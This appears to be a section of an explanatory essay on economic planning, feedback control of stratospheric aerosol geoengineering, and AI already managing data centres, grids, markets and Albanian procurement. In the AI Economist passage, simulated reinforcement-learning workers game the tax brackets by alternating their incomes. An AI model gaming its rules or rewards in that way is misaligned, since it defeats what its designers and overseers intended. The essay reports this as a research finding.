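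Friedrich Hayek had already attacked the assumption behind Lange's equations that somebody could know all the numbers in them. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, he pointed out that much economic knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. Some of it is also tacit, meaning people can use it but can't fully explain it, as when a baker judges dough by feel. Prices let people respond to facts they never learn. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why the price rose.

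Economists in the tradition of Mises and Hayek often say that this settled the debate, but Dapprich and Greenwood disagree. A planning program can pick out the efficient production methods from many possible ones. It also produces "shadow prices", which measure how much better the plan could do with one more unit of something scarce. Local managers could use these much as they use market prices, and combine them with what they know about their own factories. This is a good answer to Mises, but it answers only part of Hayek's objection, because somebody still has to tell the program which methods exist and invent new ones.

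### How long would the calculation take?

In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated the computing time for a detailed Soviet plan. He treated it as a linear programme, which finds the largest weighted total of outputs that the available resources allow, assuming that doubling a factory's inputs doubles its output. For a problem with n variables and m constraints, and an answer within ε of the best one, the best guarantee he knew of was a number of steps proportional to

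(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of variables, n, the computing time rises as n to the power of 3.5, so a problem with a thousand times as many variables takes about 30 billion times as long. Allowing an error of 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent cuts the time by only a third.

The economist Alec Nove counted 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union in 1983. Good software in 2012 could solve a problem of that size on a desktop computer in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so a plan has to treat the same coat in two cities as two goods. With only 1,000 locations, the 12 million variables become 12 billion, and computing a single plan takes about 1,000 years instead of one second.

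Several of Shalizi's assumptions favoured the planners. He gave them complete data and an agreed goal, and he left out fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway even if the plane is nearly empty, and nobody has a fast general method for problems with costs like these. But his formula is a limit for the hardest problems of a given size, and a real economy might be easier to plan.

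Allin Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) had tackled an easier problem in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*. They looked for a consistent plan, in which every industry gets the inputs it needs, rather than the best possible plan. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel. To supply 100 tonnes of steel to users, the planners need 50 tonnes of coal. Mining that coal takes another 5 tonnes of steel, which takes another 2.5 tonnes of coal, and so on. The additions shrink so quickly that a few rounds give nearly the exact answer, about 105.3 tonnes of steel and 52.6 of coal. The same mathematics gives the total labour that goes into each product, which they wanted to use in place of money costs.

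They estimated the time for 10 million products on a supercomputer from the mid-1980s:

| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Solve all the equations exactly | 1.5 million years |
| Approximate the answer in 20 rounds | 3 years |
| Approximate it, using only the inputs each product needs | 17 minutes |

The last method is so much faster because most products have few direct inputs. Cottrell and Cockshott assumed an average of 100, so the computer could ignore almost all of the 100 trillion possible links between products.

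Even the slowest of these methods is now practical. It takes about 10²² instructions, and the largest supercomputers do more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they would finish in less than three hours. The standard test for ranking supercomputers is a calculation of this kind, in which the leading machines solve more than 20 million equations.

Shalizi's problem is still much harder. These supercomputers are roughly ten million times as fast as a 2012 desktop computer. If the desktop really took five minutes to plan for 12 million variables, a modern supercomputer could plan for 12 billion in about 11 days, provided the software could use the whole machine efficiently. But a world plan would need more locations than a Soviet one. With 30,000 locations instead of 1,000, the calculation would take more than 4,000 years.

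Better algorithms could shorten the computation far more than better hardware could. Newer solvers such as PDLP, which Google researchers published in 2021, replace the slowest step in older methods with simple multiplications that graphics processors do quickly. However, they can need many more steps to reach a precise answer. Dapprich and Greenwood report that in Cockshott's tests of his own planning algorithm, the time rose only slightly faster than the number of products. At that rate, a plan a thousand times larger would take about 1,400 times as long, rather than 30 billion times. Cockshott projected that a supercomputer could plan five years of production for 200 million products in 22 minutes, but he had solved plans only for small test economies. A rough world plan therefore looks computable, but nobody has shown that a detailed one is.

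### False data and disputed goals

An exact solution is useless if the data are false. Cottrell and Cockshott left data collection out of their main argument, though they suggested elsewhere that every enterprise could report its production conditions through a national computer network. But a manager who earns a bonus for beating his target has a reason to underreport. If his factory can make 100 tractors a year and he reports that it can make only 80, he can earn the bonus easily. Shalizi notes that planners can cope with random errors but have no good mathematical remedy for lies. Economists have designed contracts that reward honest reports, but these usually have to pay people extra for information they could otherwise exploit.

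The planners would also have to decide what the economy should aim for. Making more towels may mean making fewer nappies, so someone must set how many towels a nappy is worth, and do the same for millions of other goods. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but the officials who filled in the details would still be choosing between people's interests. A dictator would face the same difficulty, because one person cannot have real preferences about 12 billion variables. Shalizi sees this as another case of Ashby's law of requisite variety.

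Cottrell and Cockshott would let shoppers make many of these choices. Workers would receive vouchers for their hours of work and spend them on consumer goods. If shoes that took two hours to make sold for three hours' worth of vouchers, the planners would make more of them, and if they sold for only one, the planners would make fewer. This is a sensible way to find out what people want, but it works by bringing back a market for consumer goods. Planners also couldn't use it to learn how much people value a reliable monsoon, because shoppers can't buy one.

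Existing markets have a related defect, since they respond only to the wants of people who can pay. A hungry family with no money has no effect on the price of bread. Shalizi therefore doesn't think everything should be left to markets, and he suggests they would work better if incomes were more equal.

A government can keep an economy within planetary limits without planning every product. Planners could add a limit on carbon dioxide to their linear programme, and the limit's shadow price would be the extra output the economy could produce by emitting one more tonne. But a government can get a similar price by capping total emissions and letting companies trade permits. It can also plan one large project and buy the parts. During the Second World War, the United States rationed steel, copper and aluminium among military and civilian producers but still bought its aircraft from private companies.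 A world government could build a sunshade in a similar way.

### Cybersyn and OGAS

Two governments tried to build national computer networks for managing a socialist economy. In Chile, Salvador Allende's government had taken over many companies and lacked people to run them. In 1971 it hired the British management scientist Stafford Beer, who applied Ashby's ideas about regulation to organisations. His project, Cybersyn, collected daily figures from factories, such as output, stocks of raw materials, energy use and absent workers. The figures were sent by telex, a network of machines for sending typed messages. A computer program in Santiago checked them for unusual changes, and the factory would get a chance to fix a problem before its superiors heard of it. Cybersyn was mainly a warning system for state companies. It did not calculate prices or a plan for the whole economy.

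In October 1972 a strike by truck owners threatened Santiago's food supply. Officials used the telex network to find out which roads were open and where they could get fuel and vehicles. People who worked on the project later claimed that this helped the government supply the city using about 200 trucks while some 40,000 drivers were on strike.

The evidence for this success is thin. Most of it comes from Cybersyn's builders, and nobody measured how much food would have arrived without the network. The telex machines did the useful work, with little help from the statistical software. The strike ended in November after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. The historian Eden Medina found in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), the main history of the project, that by May 1973 the system included only about a quarter of the nationalised companies, some only partly. Cybersyn's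 operations room was still a prototype when the military overthrew Allende that September.

The Soviet plan was far larger. From 1962 Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist in Kyiv, promoted a national network later known as OGAS. It would have connected a centre in Moscow to about 200 regional centres and 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. It would also have given Soviet planners much better information than they had. Cottrell and Cockshott note that the first Soviet model of how industries supplied one another, built in 1960, distinguished only 157 products.

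Benjamin Peters argues in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) that rivalry within the government stopped OGAS. Ministries drew power from controlling their own figures, and a shared network would have exposed those figures to others. The finance ministry and the statistical administration also competed for control of the project. When the Politburo considered OGAS in October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it, and only a reduced version was approved. Ministries then built separate systems, many of which could not exchange data.

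Part of this account relies on Glushkov's own recollections, and Soviet computers were also scarce and often incompatible, so we can't tell from OGAS whether a working network would have improved the economy. But its history shows that organisations still compete when private companies are abolished. The departments of a world government would have the same reasons to guard their data.

### Planning inside giant companies

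Large companies already plan a great deal without internal markets. Walmart connected its stores to its Arkansas headquarters by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 it had a system that generated each store's orders automatically (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*). Managers at headquarters decide what each store stocks, so stores don't bid against each other for goods. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski take this as evidence that large-scale planning works.

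Defenders of markets reply that Walmart plans using prices from outside the company. It knows what suppliers charge, what workers could earn elsewhere, and what rival shops charge for the same goods. If it misjudges what people want, its customers can leave. It also has a single goal, profit, which Shalizi calls "unambiguous and blinkered", whereas a government has to weigh goals that people disagree about. One of Walmart's largest stores carries more than 100,000 items, only about 1 percent of Nove's 12 million products.

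Companies show that prices are not the only way to coordinate people, but they are a poor model for a planned world because a planner who ran everything would have no outside prices to copy. Even the Soviet bloc used outside prices, basing those for trade among its members on averages of world market prices. A world planner could keep some markets to provide prices, but then it would not have replaced markets.

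### Can AI collect local knowledge?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's objection. Software can record what local people know and can study examples of their work to learn skills they can't describe. Hayek thought a shopkeeper would know about surplus stock that a distant executive could not see, but managers at Walmart's headquarters can now see it in the sales data. AI could also process much more of this information than a human manager could.

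Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés, and compares who should own the equipment. If important knowledge stays in the managers' heads, the managers should own it, because ownership gives them more reason to learn what their customers like. If the knowledge can be transferred, the answer depends on two quantities. The first, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates both cafés. The second, α, is the share of the value of that effort that a manager could achieve without headquarters. Central ownership is certainly better if

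λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could achieve 20 percent alone, coordination would have to make effort more than 60 percent more valuable.

Processing power enters when there are N managers and headquarters can handle only K of them. The condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 managers and the same 20 percent, a headquarters that could handle only 10 of them would have to make effort about 12 times as valuable. If AI let it handle all 100, it would have to make effort only about 20 percent more valuable.

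Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support their argument with evidence of growing concentration. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. Much of that growth came before modern AI and through competition between companies, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if one planner replaced them all. They also accept some limits to centralisation. AI may handle rare situations badly, signals take time to travel, and people may want humans to make certain decisions. Hitzig listed an affiliation with OpenAI when the two presented the work, which is relevant because they predict such large effects from AI.

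The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could also move knowledge away from the center. The headquarters of a restaurant chain, for example, knows a lot about marketing and supply chains. If AI gave that knowledge to local owners, they might no longer need the chain. AI might also spread quickly, as the internet did, and let one person do work that used to take a department. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. He also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and command economies from a model of a company.

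That last doubt matters most for a world planner. The model assumes everyone can bargain over a shared surplus, and it doesn't explain how a planner would value goods without markets. Even if knowledge could be transferred, people could still lie about it.

Relying on AI could reduce the knowledge available to collect. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises work by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. When people learn about their own problems, they also add to what everyone knows. AI agents that do the work for them give them less reason to learn, and in the model this could gradually destroy society's stock of useful general knowledge. The result is theoretical and doesn't directly address Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument. Still, if farmers stopped watching the weather because a planner told them when to sow, they would eventually have little knowledge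 to pass on to the planner.

### The AI Economist

Stephan Zheng and colleagues tested an AI policymaker in a simulated economy. In *The AI Economist* (2020), simulated workers with different levels of skill gather wood and stone, trade them, and earn money by building houses. Each worker learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that bring more income for less effort. A separate AI planner learns to set income tax rates. It sees public information such as workers' locations and incomes, and tries to improve a combination of equality and productivity.

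Training the planner and the workers at once is difficult because each keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. The workers therefore practise with random taxes before the planner begins to learn. The planner has to apply the same tax brackets to everyone, and the workers find ways to game them, such as alternating between high and low incomes to reduce their tax.

In the 2020 paper, the AI's taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16 percent compared with taxes set by a well-known formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. When human players took the workers' place in a simplified version, the AI's taxes did about as well as Saez's on that measure. *The AI Economist* (2021), a later version of the paper, also tested an economy that lasts only one step, for which theory gives the correct tax rates. The AI found nearly the same rates, which is a useful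 check that the method works.

The results for more complicated economies are harder to interpret. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax policies depends on how welfare is measured and assumes that the simulation includes every way people would respond. The simulated workers can't move abroad, hide income or vote out the planner, and each economy has only a handful of them. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a companion study that applied the approach to pandemic policy, describes itself as a proof of concept and does not endorse using its policies in the real world.

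Even a perfect version of the AI Economist would not be a central planner in Mises's sense. It sets taxes, while the workers decide what to gather and build, and trade wood and stone at prices they agree on.

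## Can an algorithm steer the climate?

A world planner would need data on millions of goods and an agreed value for each, but a controller for stratospheric aerosols needs far less. In climate models, researchers have already automated aerosol control with three temperature measurements, four injection sites and one decision a year.

They could instead have calculated a century of injections in advance and kept to the schedule whatever happened. Engineers call this open-loop control, and it works only as well as the model behind it. Cavraro (2024), in *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications*, illustrates the danger with three models of the economy and climate that researchers use to plan energy policy. For the same middle-of-the-road scenario, the models put coal use at 235, 431 and 510 exajoules. Closed-loop control, or feedback control, measures what happened and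 corrects the next action, which is how a thermostat can keep a room at 20 °C without any information about the insulation.

### How feedback removes an error

Suppose greenhouse gases have warmed the planet to 1 °C above its set point, and each 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide injected a year would cool it by 1 °C. (All numbers here are illustrative.) A simple rule is to inject 10 million tonnes a year for each degree of warming that remains. The temperature then settles at 0.5 °C above the set point, where the injections are 5 million tonnes a year, enough to hold it there. It can't settle at the set point, because the injections would stop and the warming would return. A stronger response would shrink the gap but not close it. At 90 million tonnes a year per degree, 0.1 °C would remain.

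Engineers remove the remaining error by also responding to the sum of past errors. Suppose the rule adds up the errors from every year so far and injects an extra 5 million tonnes a year for each degree of that total. Suppose too that the temperature moves halfway each year towards the level that the current injections would eventually produce. In the first year, the injection is 10 + 5, or 15 million tonnes. That rate would eventually take the planet to 0.5 °C below the set point, so after one year the temperature has fallen halfway there, from 1 °C above the set point to 0.25 °C above it.

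| Year | Warming left at the start | Injection for the current error | Injection for accumulated error | Total (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 °C | 10.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 0.25 °C | 2.5 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 0.19 °C | 1.9 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 0.11 °C | 1.1 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 0.03 °C | 0.3 | 9.6 | 9.9 |

By the tenth year, nearly all of the injection comes from the accumulated error. That total stops growing once the error reaches zero but doesn't disappear, so injections continue at the 10 million tonnes the warming requires. The accumulating term can also be too strong. With 20 million tonnes instead of 5, the rule would inject 30 million tonnes in the first year, and the planet would start the second year half a degree too cold.

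### Three temperature targets and four injection sites

Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2017), in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*, applied this kind of rule in a detailed model of the atmosphere, oceans and ice. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work. The goal was to hold three features of the climate at their 2020 levels until 2099 while greenhouse gas emissions rose very fast:

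- The global mean temperature.
- The difference between the hemispheres. The controller multiplies the temperature at each latitude by the sine of the latitude, which is positive in the north and negative in the south, and takes the average.
- The difference between the equator and the poles. Here the multiplier is ½(3 sin²ψ − 1), where ψ is the latitude. It equals −½ at the equator and 1 at the poles.

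Greenhouse warming raises all three figures, because the north warms faster than the south and the poles warm faster than the tropics. Earlier simulations that dimmed the Sun evenly, or injected aerosols only in the tropics, lowered the global mean but left the poles too warm. They also tended to cool the north more than the south, which can shift tropical rainfall.

The model's injection sites were at 15° and 30° north and south, about 5 kilometres above the bottom of the stratosphere. The controller could vary the amount injected at each site to produce a layer that was fairly even, thicker in one hemisphere, or thicker towards the poles.

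Each year's injection starts from a forecast. Without SAI, the model warmed by 0.0595 °C a year. One unit of optical depth, a measure of how strongly the aerosol layer blocks light, cooled it by about 5.26 °C. Dividing the two gives 0.011, the optical depth that the operators expected to add each year. As Conant and Ashby's cow does when its skin senses cold air, the controller can therefore act before an error appears. The feedback then corrects the forecast. For the global mean, the correction to the optical depth is

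0.028 × (latest error) + 0.028 × (sum of all errors so far)

If the planet is 0.5 °C too warm after the first year, the correction is 0.028, which would eventually cool it by about 0.15 °C. If it is still 0.5 °C too warm a year later, the correction rises to 0.042. Similar equations correct the other two figures, with extra terms because a thicker layer also changes the differences between regions. Finally, the algorithm converts the result into tonnes of sulphur dioxide for each site.

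A person could do this calculation in a spreadsheet. Cavraro proposes two nested loops for systems of this kind, a slow one that sets the dose every few months or years and a fast one that makes sure the equipment delivers it. As with the sunshade, people could approve each change to the dose and leave the fast loop to software.

### What the simulations found

The controller met all three targets. In a typical year, the global mean was within about 0.19 °C of its 2020 level, and the other two figures were within 0.06 and 0.04 °C. But in the last year, the controller injected 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, about 60 percent of what people now emit as pollution. The layer's average optical depth was 0.52, compared with a brief peak of about 0.2 in a similar model's simulation of the Pinatubo eruption. Stopping the injections suddenly at that point would have caused a severe termination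 shock.

The controller did less well on features it did not target. Global rainfall fell below its 2020 level, though it stayed above the preindustrial level. Aerosols can reflect sunlight only when the Sun is up, whereas greenhouse gases warm the high latitudes most in winter. To meet its annual targets, the controller therefore cooled those latitudes too much in summer and too little in winter. Arctic sea ice in September grew beyond its 2020 extent.

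The model took so much computing time that Kravitz and colleagues had only one simulation of the programme. Simone Tilmes and colleagues then ran 20 simulations under the same high emissions, which they called the Geoengineering Large Ensemble (2018). A newer collection of simulations, ARISE-SAI, assumes moderate emissions. In *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2024), Brody, Visioni and colleagues used it to study what happens if governments start SAI in 2045 instead of 2035. They had ten runs of each programme, all with the same four sites and the same type of controller.

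The late programme reached its target temperature, but in the final decade it needed about 20 percent more sulphur dioxide a year than an early programme with the same target, because the Earth had absorbed extra heat during the delay. By 2055 to 2069, the two produced similar patterns of temperature and rainfall. Both kept the tropical rain belt roughly in place, while it drifted south without SAI. Both also reduced global rainfall to below its 2015–2035 average, whereas it rose without SAI. The deep ocean kept warming in every case, so the climate was still changing even when the surface temperature was steady.

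### Reinforcement learning and climate emulators

The Kravitz controller has three broad targets and relies on the climate responding roughly in proportion to the dose. In *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019) proposed a more ambitious controller, trained by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that the AI Economist used for taxes. It would set the amount of aerosol in each of 73 latitude bands. Its reward would depend on the grid cell with the worst outcome, so it could not score well by sacrificing one place to improve the average.

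Ten possible doses at each of four sites give 10,000 combinations, and just two possible doses in each of 73 bands give over nine billion trillion. To handle so many choices, Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold planned to use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action from a small sample of trials. Even that sample would take too long to collect from a full climate model, so they proposed training a second neural network, called an emulator, to imitate the British climate model HadCM3 in a fraction of the computing time.

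The 2019 paper contains preliminary simulation output but no trained controller. Operators probably could not control 73 bands separately, because winds carry the particles far from where aircraft release them. Basing the reward on the worst outcome also has a political drawback, because one thinly populated grid cell could determine the dose for everyone else.

Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025), in *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for solar geoengineering in an idealised global climate model. It learned stable and plausible strategies within several dozen simulations, which suggests that a simple climate model may not need an emulator. They also found that the best strategy depends on when the programme starts. The controller learned entirely in simulation. One for a real programme would have to do the same, because learning by trial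 and error takes many trials, and a bad trial on the real climate could ruin harvests.

A newer approach uses calculus instead of trial and error. In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) used an atmospheric model that calculates how a small change in each control would affect the result, for all the controls at once. They warmed the model's oceans by 4 °C, then used an optimiser to find how much to cool the water in five latitude bands so that land temperatures returned to normal.

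Weather is chaotic, so these calculations soon become unreliable. They pointed in nearly the right direction over one or two weeks, but were typically off by more than 40 degrees over four weeks. An error of 90 degrees would make them useless. Dubey and colleagues therefore optimised eight days at a time, applying each result before moving on to the next eight. Over two years, this removed about 92 percent of the warming on land.

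The location of the cooling mattered more than its timing. With the same total amount of cooling, an even pattern reduced the squared temperature error by a factor of 21, and the optimised pattern by a factor of 27. When Dubey and colleagues held each band at the optimiser's average setting, the results were about as good as when the settings changed every eight days. On this evidence, an AI could help to design a programme without continuously adjusting it.

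The experiment leaves out most of what makes SAI difficult. It changed sea temperatures directly, with no aerosols, no aircraft and no slow response from the ocean. Dubey and colleagues describe it as a demonstration of an algorithm, not something anyone could deploy.

### What feedback can't fix

Natural variability hides the effects of an action. In Kravitz and colleagues' simulation, some regional differences in temperature and rainfall remained in the last 20 years, but none was statistically significant. Some may have been side effects of the aerosols, but one simulation isn't enough to distinguish those from chance.

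Suppose SAI reduces a region's rainfall by 3 percent, where rainfall typically varies by 15 percent from year to year. Scientists comparing averages before and after would need about 200 years of data on each side for the difference to be twice its standard error. If SAI reduced rainfall by 10 percent, they would need 18 years on each side. They can shorten the wait by looking for a pattern across many regions, but that helps less in determining who caused one district's drought.

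The controller adds aerosols after a warm year whether the cause was carbon dioxide, a weak aerosol dose or El Niño. A court that had to compensate farmers would need to know the cause. An aerosol programme could therefore stay very close to its temperature target for decades while its members still disagreed about who owed compensation, how much and to whom.

Delays are a bigger problem for the controller. Before their main simulation, Kravitz and colleagues estimated the effect of each site from ten-year tests. The Southern Ocean cools very little in ten years, so the estimates implied that injections at 15° south would have to increase steadily. Over the following decades the ocean responded, and the feedback kept injections at that site very low. The forecast for the whole layer had also been about 40 percent too high. This supports using feedback, since a fixed schedule would have kept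 the mistake. But the feedback loop takes about 15 years to settle, which is longer than most governments stay in office.

Feedback also works only on errors that operators can reverse. Brody and colleagues warn that their model may not adequately represent tipping points. If an ice sheet began to collapse while the planet was too warm, cooling the planet again might not save it.

Models can go wrong in conditions on which they were never trained or tested. Dubey and colleagues repeated their experiment in LUCIE, an AI emulator trained on a reconstruction of past weather. When they warmed its oceans by 4 °C, its land warmed by only 1.8 °C, compared with 3.8 °C in their main model. Cooling all five bands by 4 °C left LUCIE's land temperatures with a slightly larger squared error than no cooling. A controller trained only on LUCIE would therefore be tuned to land that responds much less to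 ocean temperatures than it does in the main model. NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning, responded much more like the main model but became unstable after about a year.

More conventional models have weaknesses too. Dubey and colleagues cite a study in which two versions of the same climate model produced substantially different strategies for the same aerosol objectives. Kravitz and colleagues had not tested their aerosol controller in a second model, although a similar controller for dimming the Sun had earlier succeeded in two models. They also doubt that anyone could validate a model for such large injections before a programme began. No eruption measured with modern instruments has come close to sustaining injections of 51 million tonnes a year.

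The number of controls sets another limit, as Ashby's law would suggest. With three bands instead of five, Dubey and colleagues' optimiser still removed about three quarters of the warming on land but did nothing to restore the pattern of rainfall. Seven bands improved temperature considerably further but rainfall only a little. Splitting the five bands into 30 patches made the results worse, possibly because the optimiser had more ways to get stuck on a mediocre solution.

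### Who chooses the set point?

An optimiser finds the best way to reach a goal, but a carelessly chosen goal can produce absurd results. In *On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering*, Soldatenko and Yusupov (2017) used a model with one variable, the global mean temperature. They required the temperature in 2100 to equal its 2020 level and minimised aerosol use over that period, measured by the square of the aerosol layer's reflectivity.

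The mathematically optimal plan is to do almost nothing for decades and then increase the aerosols exponentially. For high emissions, the equations imply that warming since 2020 would peak at about 2.8 °C in the mid-2080s before the aerosols cancelled it by 2100. This plan correctly solves the problem as posed, but it would be a terrible policy. A limit on warming in the years before 2100 would rule it out, but somebody would have to choose that limit.

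Careful people can also choose different goals. Dubey and colleagues tried one goal that counted only the average temperature on land and another that also counted how temperature varied from place to place. The optimiser removed between 92 and 94 percent of the average warming with either goal, so the two results would look equally good to anyone who judged them by average temperature alone. But with the first goal, it cooled the ocean most at the equator, which left the equatorial region too dry. With the second, it spread the cooling more evenly, and the error in equatorial rainfall was almost ten times smaller.

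In that experiment, most people would prefer the second goal, but a global set point is harder to choose. The ARISE-SAI simulations include a target of 1.5 °C above the preindustrial level, which roughly preserves the climate of 2020–2039, and a target of 1.0 °C, which restores that of 2000–2019. One government could defend 1.5 °C because people have already adapted to it and it takes less aerosol, while another could defend 1.0 °C because it would mean fewer heat deaths. A hot country would probably favour the lower target, and a cold country with newly productive farmland might favour the higher one.

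Suppose 900 million people live in a hot region that does best at 1.0 °C, and 100 million live in a cold region that does best at 1.5 °C. These numbers are again illustrative. As in the example of countries A, B and C, each person's loss is the square of the gap between their region's best temperature and the actual one.

| Instruction to the optimiser | Set point | Loss per person, hot region | Loss per person, cold region | Average loss |
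|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the average loss as small as possible | 1.05 °C | 0.0025 | 0.2025 | 0.0225 |
| Make the worst-off person's loss as small as possible | 1.25 °C | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

Both instructions are defensible. The first treats everyone's losses as equally important, and the second protects a minority from bearing nearly all of the harm. The optimiser solves both problems exactly, so more computing power would not change either answer. A better climate model would not either, because the disagreement is about how to weigh one group's losses against another's. Kravitz and colleagues called the choice of objectives "a task that we are not qualified to undertake".

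An optimiser could still narrow the argument by eliminating plans that are worse than another in every way the participants care about. In Dubey and colleagues' main model, cooling all five bands by 4 °C took more cooling than the optimised pattern and was worse at restoring the patterns of temperature, rainfall, evaporation and humidity on land. But it came closer to the target average temperature, so someone who cared only about the average could still prefer it.

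Even after governments agree on a target temperature, an operator could enter it incorrectly. Brody and colleagues intended their simulated 2045 programme to have a target of 1.5 °C, but they mistakenly ran it at 1.37 °C, and the controller held the planet there. In a typical year of Kravitz and colleagues' simulation, the global mean temperature missed its target by more than that 0.13 °C difference. Noticing such a mistake from the temperature record alone could take years in a real programme, so outsiders would need access to the controller's settings as well as its results.

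## Which large systems does AI run today, and how well?

Researchers have tested climate controllers only in simulations, but software already helps run parts of many real systems. In some it only gives advice, in others it acts unless an operator objects, and in a few it acts before any operator could object.

### Data centres and power grids

Google has let AI control the cooling at several of its data centres since 2018. An earlier version only recommended settings for fans, ventilation and other equipment, and managers decided whether to use them. Those recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by around 40 percent, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

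VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018) describes a system that compares billions of possible actions every five minutes. It discards any action it has little confidence in, according to Google DeepMind (2018), and checks the rest against the operators' safety limits. The data centre's own control system then checks the instructions again. Operators can switch from AI control to the local controls at any time. Over nine months, the system's improvement on the old controls grew from 12 to 30 percent.

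An aerosol programme could copy much of this design, with an AI choosing doses within fixed limits and a simple feedback rule like Kravitz and colleagues' as the fallback. But its operators might need years to recognise a bad decision, whereas a data centre's operators can see within minutes that a room is getting too warm.

Power grids already rely on automation that acts without human approval, although most of it isn't AI. Automatic controls adjust the output of power stations every few seconds to keep supply and demand balanced, and relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second. Both follow rules that engineers write in advance and can test. Grid operators mostly use AI for forecasts and advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, the main grid operator in Texas, describes machine learning as a source of "real-time insights and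 recommendations" for control-room staff. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, hopes AI can help operators who have more data than they can absorb, but wants them to understand its risks.

The rules for control rooms are based on people being in charge. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the continent's grids, which require certified human operators in the main real-time jobs. NERC has also published a white paper on AI in those jobs. HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a vendor's guide for utilities, warns that NERC's security standards were not written for self-learning AI. Such a model can change after a utility approves it, so the utility needs a way to check whether the approval still holds. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply.

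Human operators can't intervene if they don't know something is wrong. In August 2003, a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room. The operators didn't realise for more than an hour that their part of the grid was failing, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A committee with a veto over an aerosol programme would have the same weakness if the AI it supervised also supplied all its information.

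### The flash crash

Financial markets show what can happen when many automated systems react to one another. On 6 May 2010, a fund company began selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The company had set its program to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the events in a joint report later that year.

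High-frequency trading firms, whose programs hold contracts very briefly, bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume without adding lasting demand, so the fund's program sold faster. If rapid resale raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program's rule would raise its sales in the next minute from 900 to 3,600.

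At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9 percent. Some shares traded for a cent. An automatic safety mechanism at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The fund's program was only one cause. Markets were already nervous that day, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market with orders he meant to cancel. But the fund's program followed its instructions exactly, and the high-frequency programs worked as their owners intended. Two countries' aerosol controllers could likewise work well separately but interfere with each other if each treated the other's cooling as an error to correct. The countries could not pause the climate or reverse a failed monsoon, as an exchange can pause trading for five seconds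 or cancel trades.

Financial firms now use AI widely but seldom let it decide alone. A survey published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024 found that 75 percent of firms used AI. Of the uses they reported, 55 percent involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, warned in the same month that firms relying on the same few models and suppliers might all react the same way. Both findings predate the latest AI agents, so the share of autonomous decisions may have risen since. Firms remain legally responsible for the orders their programs place.

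### An AI minister and an AI adviser

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named the AI system Diella "minister" for public procurement. He promised it would make public tenders completely free of corruption, and said decisions about them would move step by step from the ministries to Diella. His government gave no details at the time of how people would oversee it.

Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's public services website. The figures for its work come from that job, in which it had helped issue about 36,600 digital documents by the time of its promotion. This clerical work is useful, but it is little evidence of whether Diella can compare bids for a motorway.

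Diella is not legally an independent minister. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it, and Albania's constitution was written for human ministers. Replacing some officials with software also leaves other officials in control of the software. In December 2025, prosecutors placed the director of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

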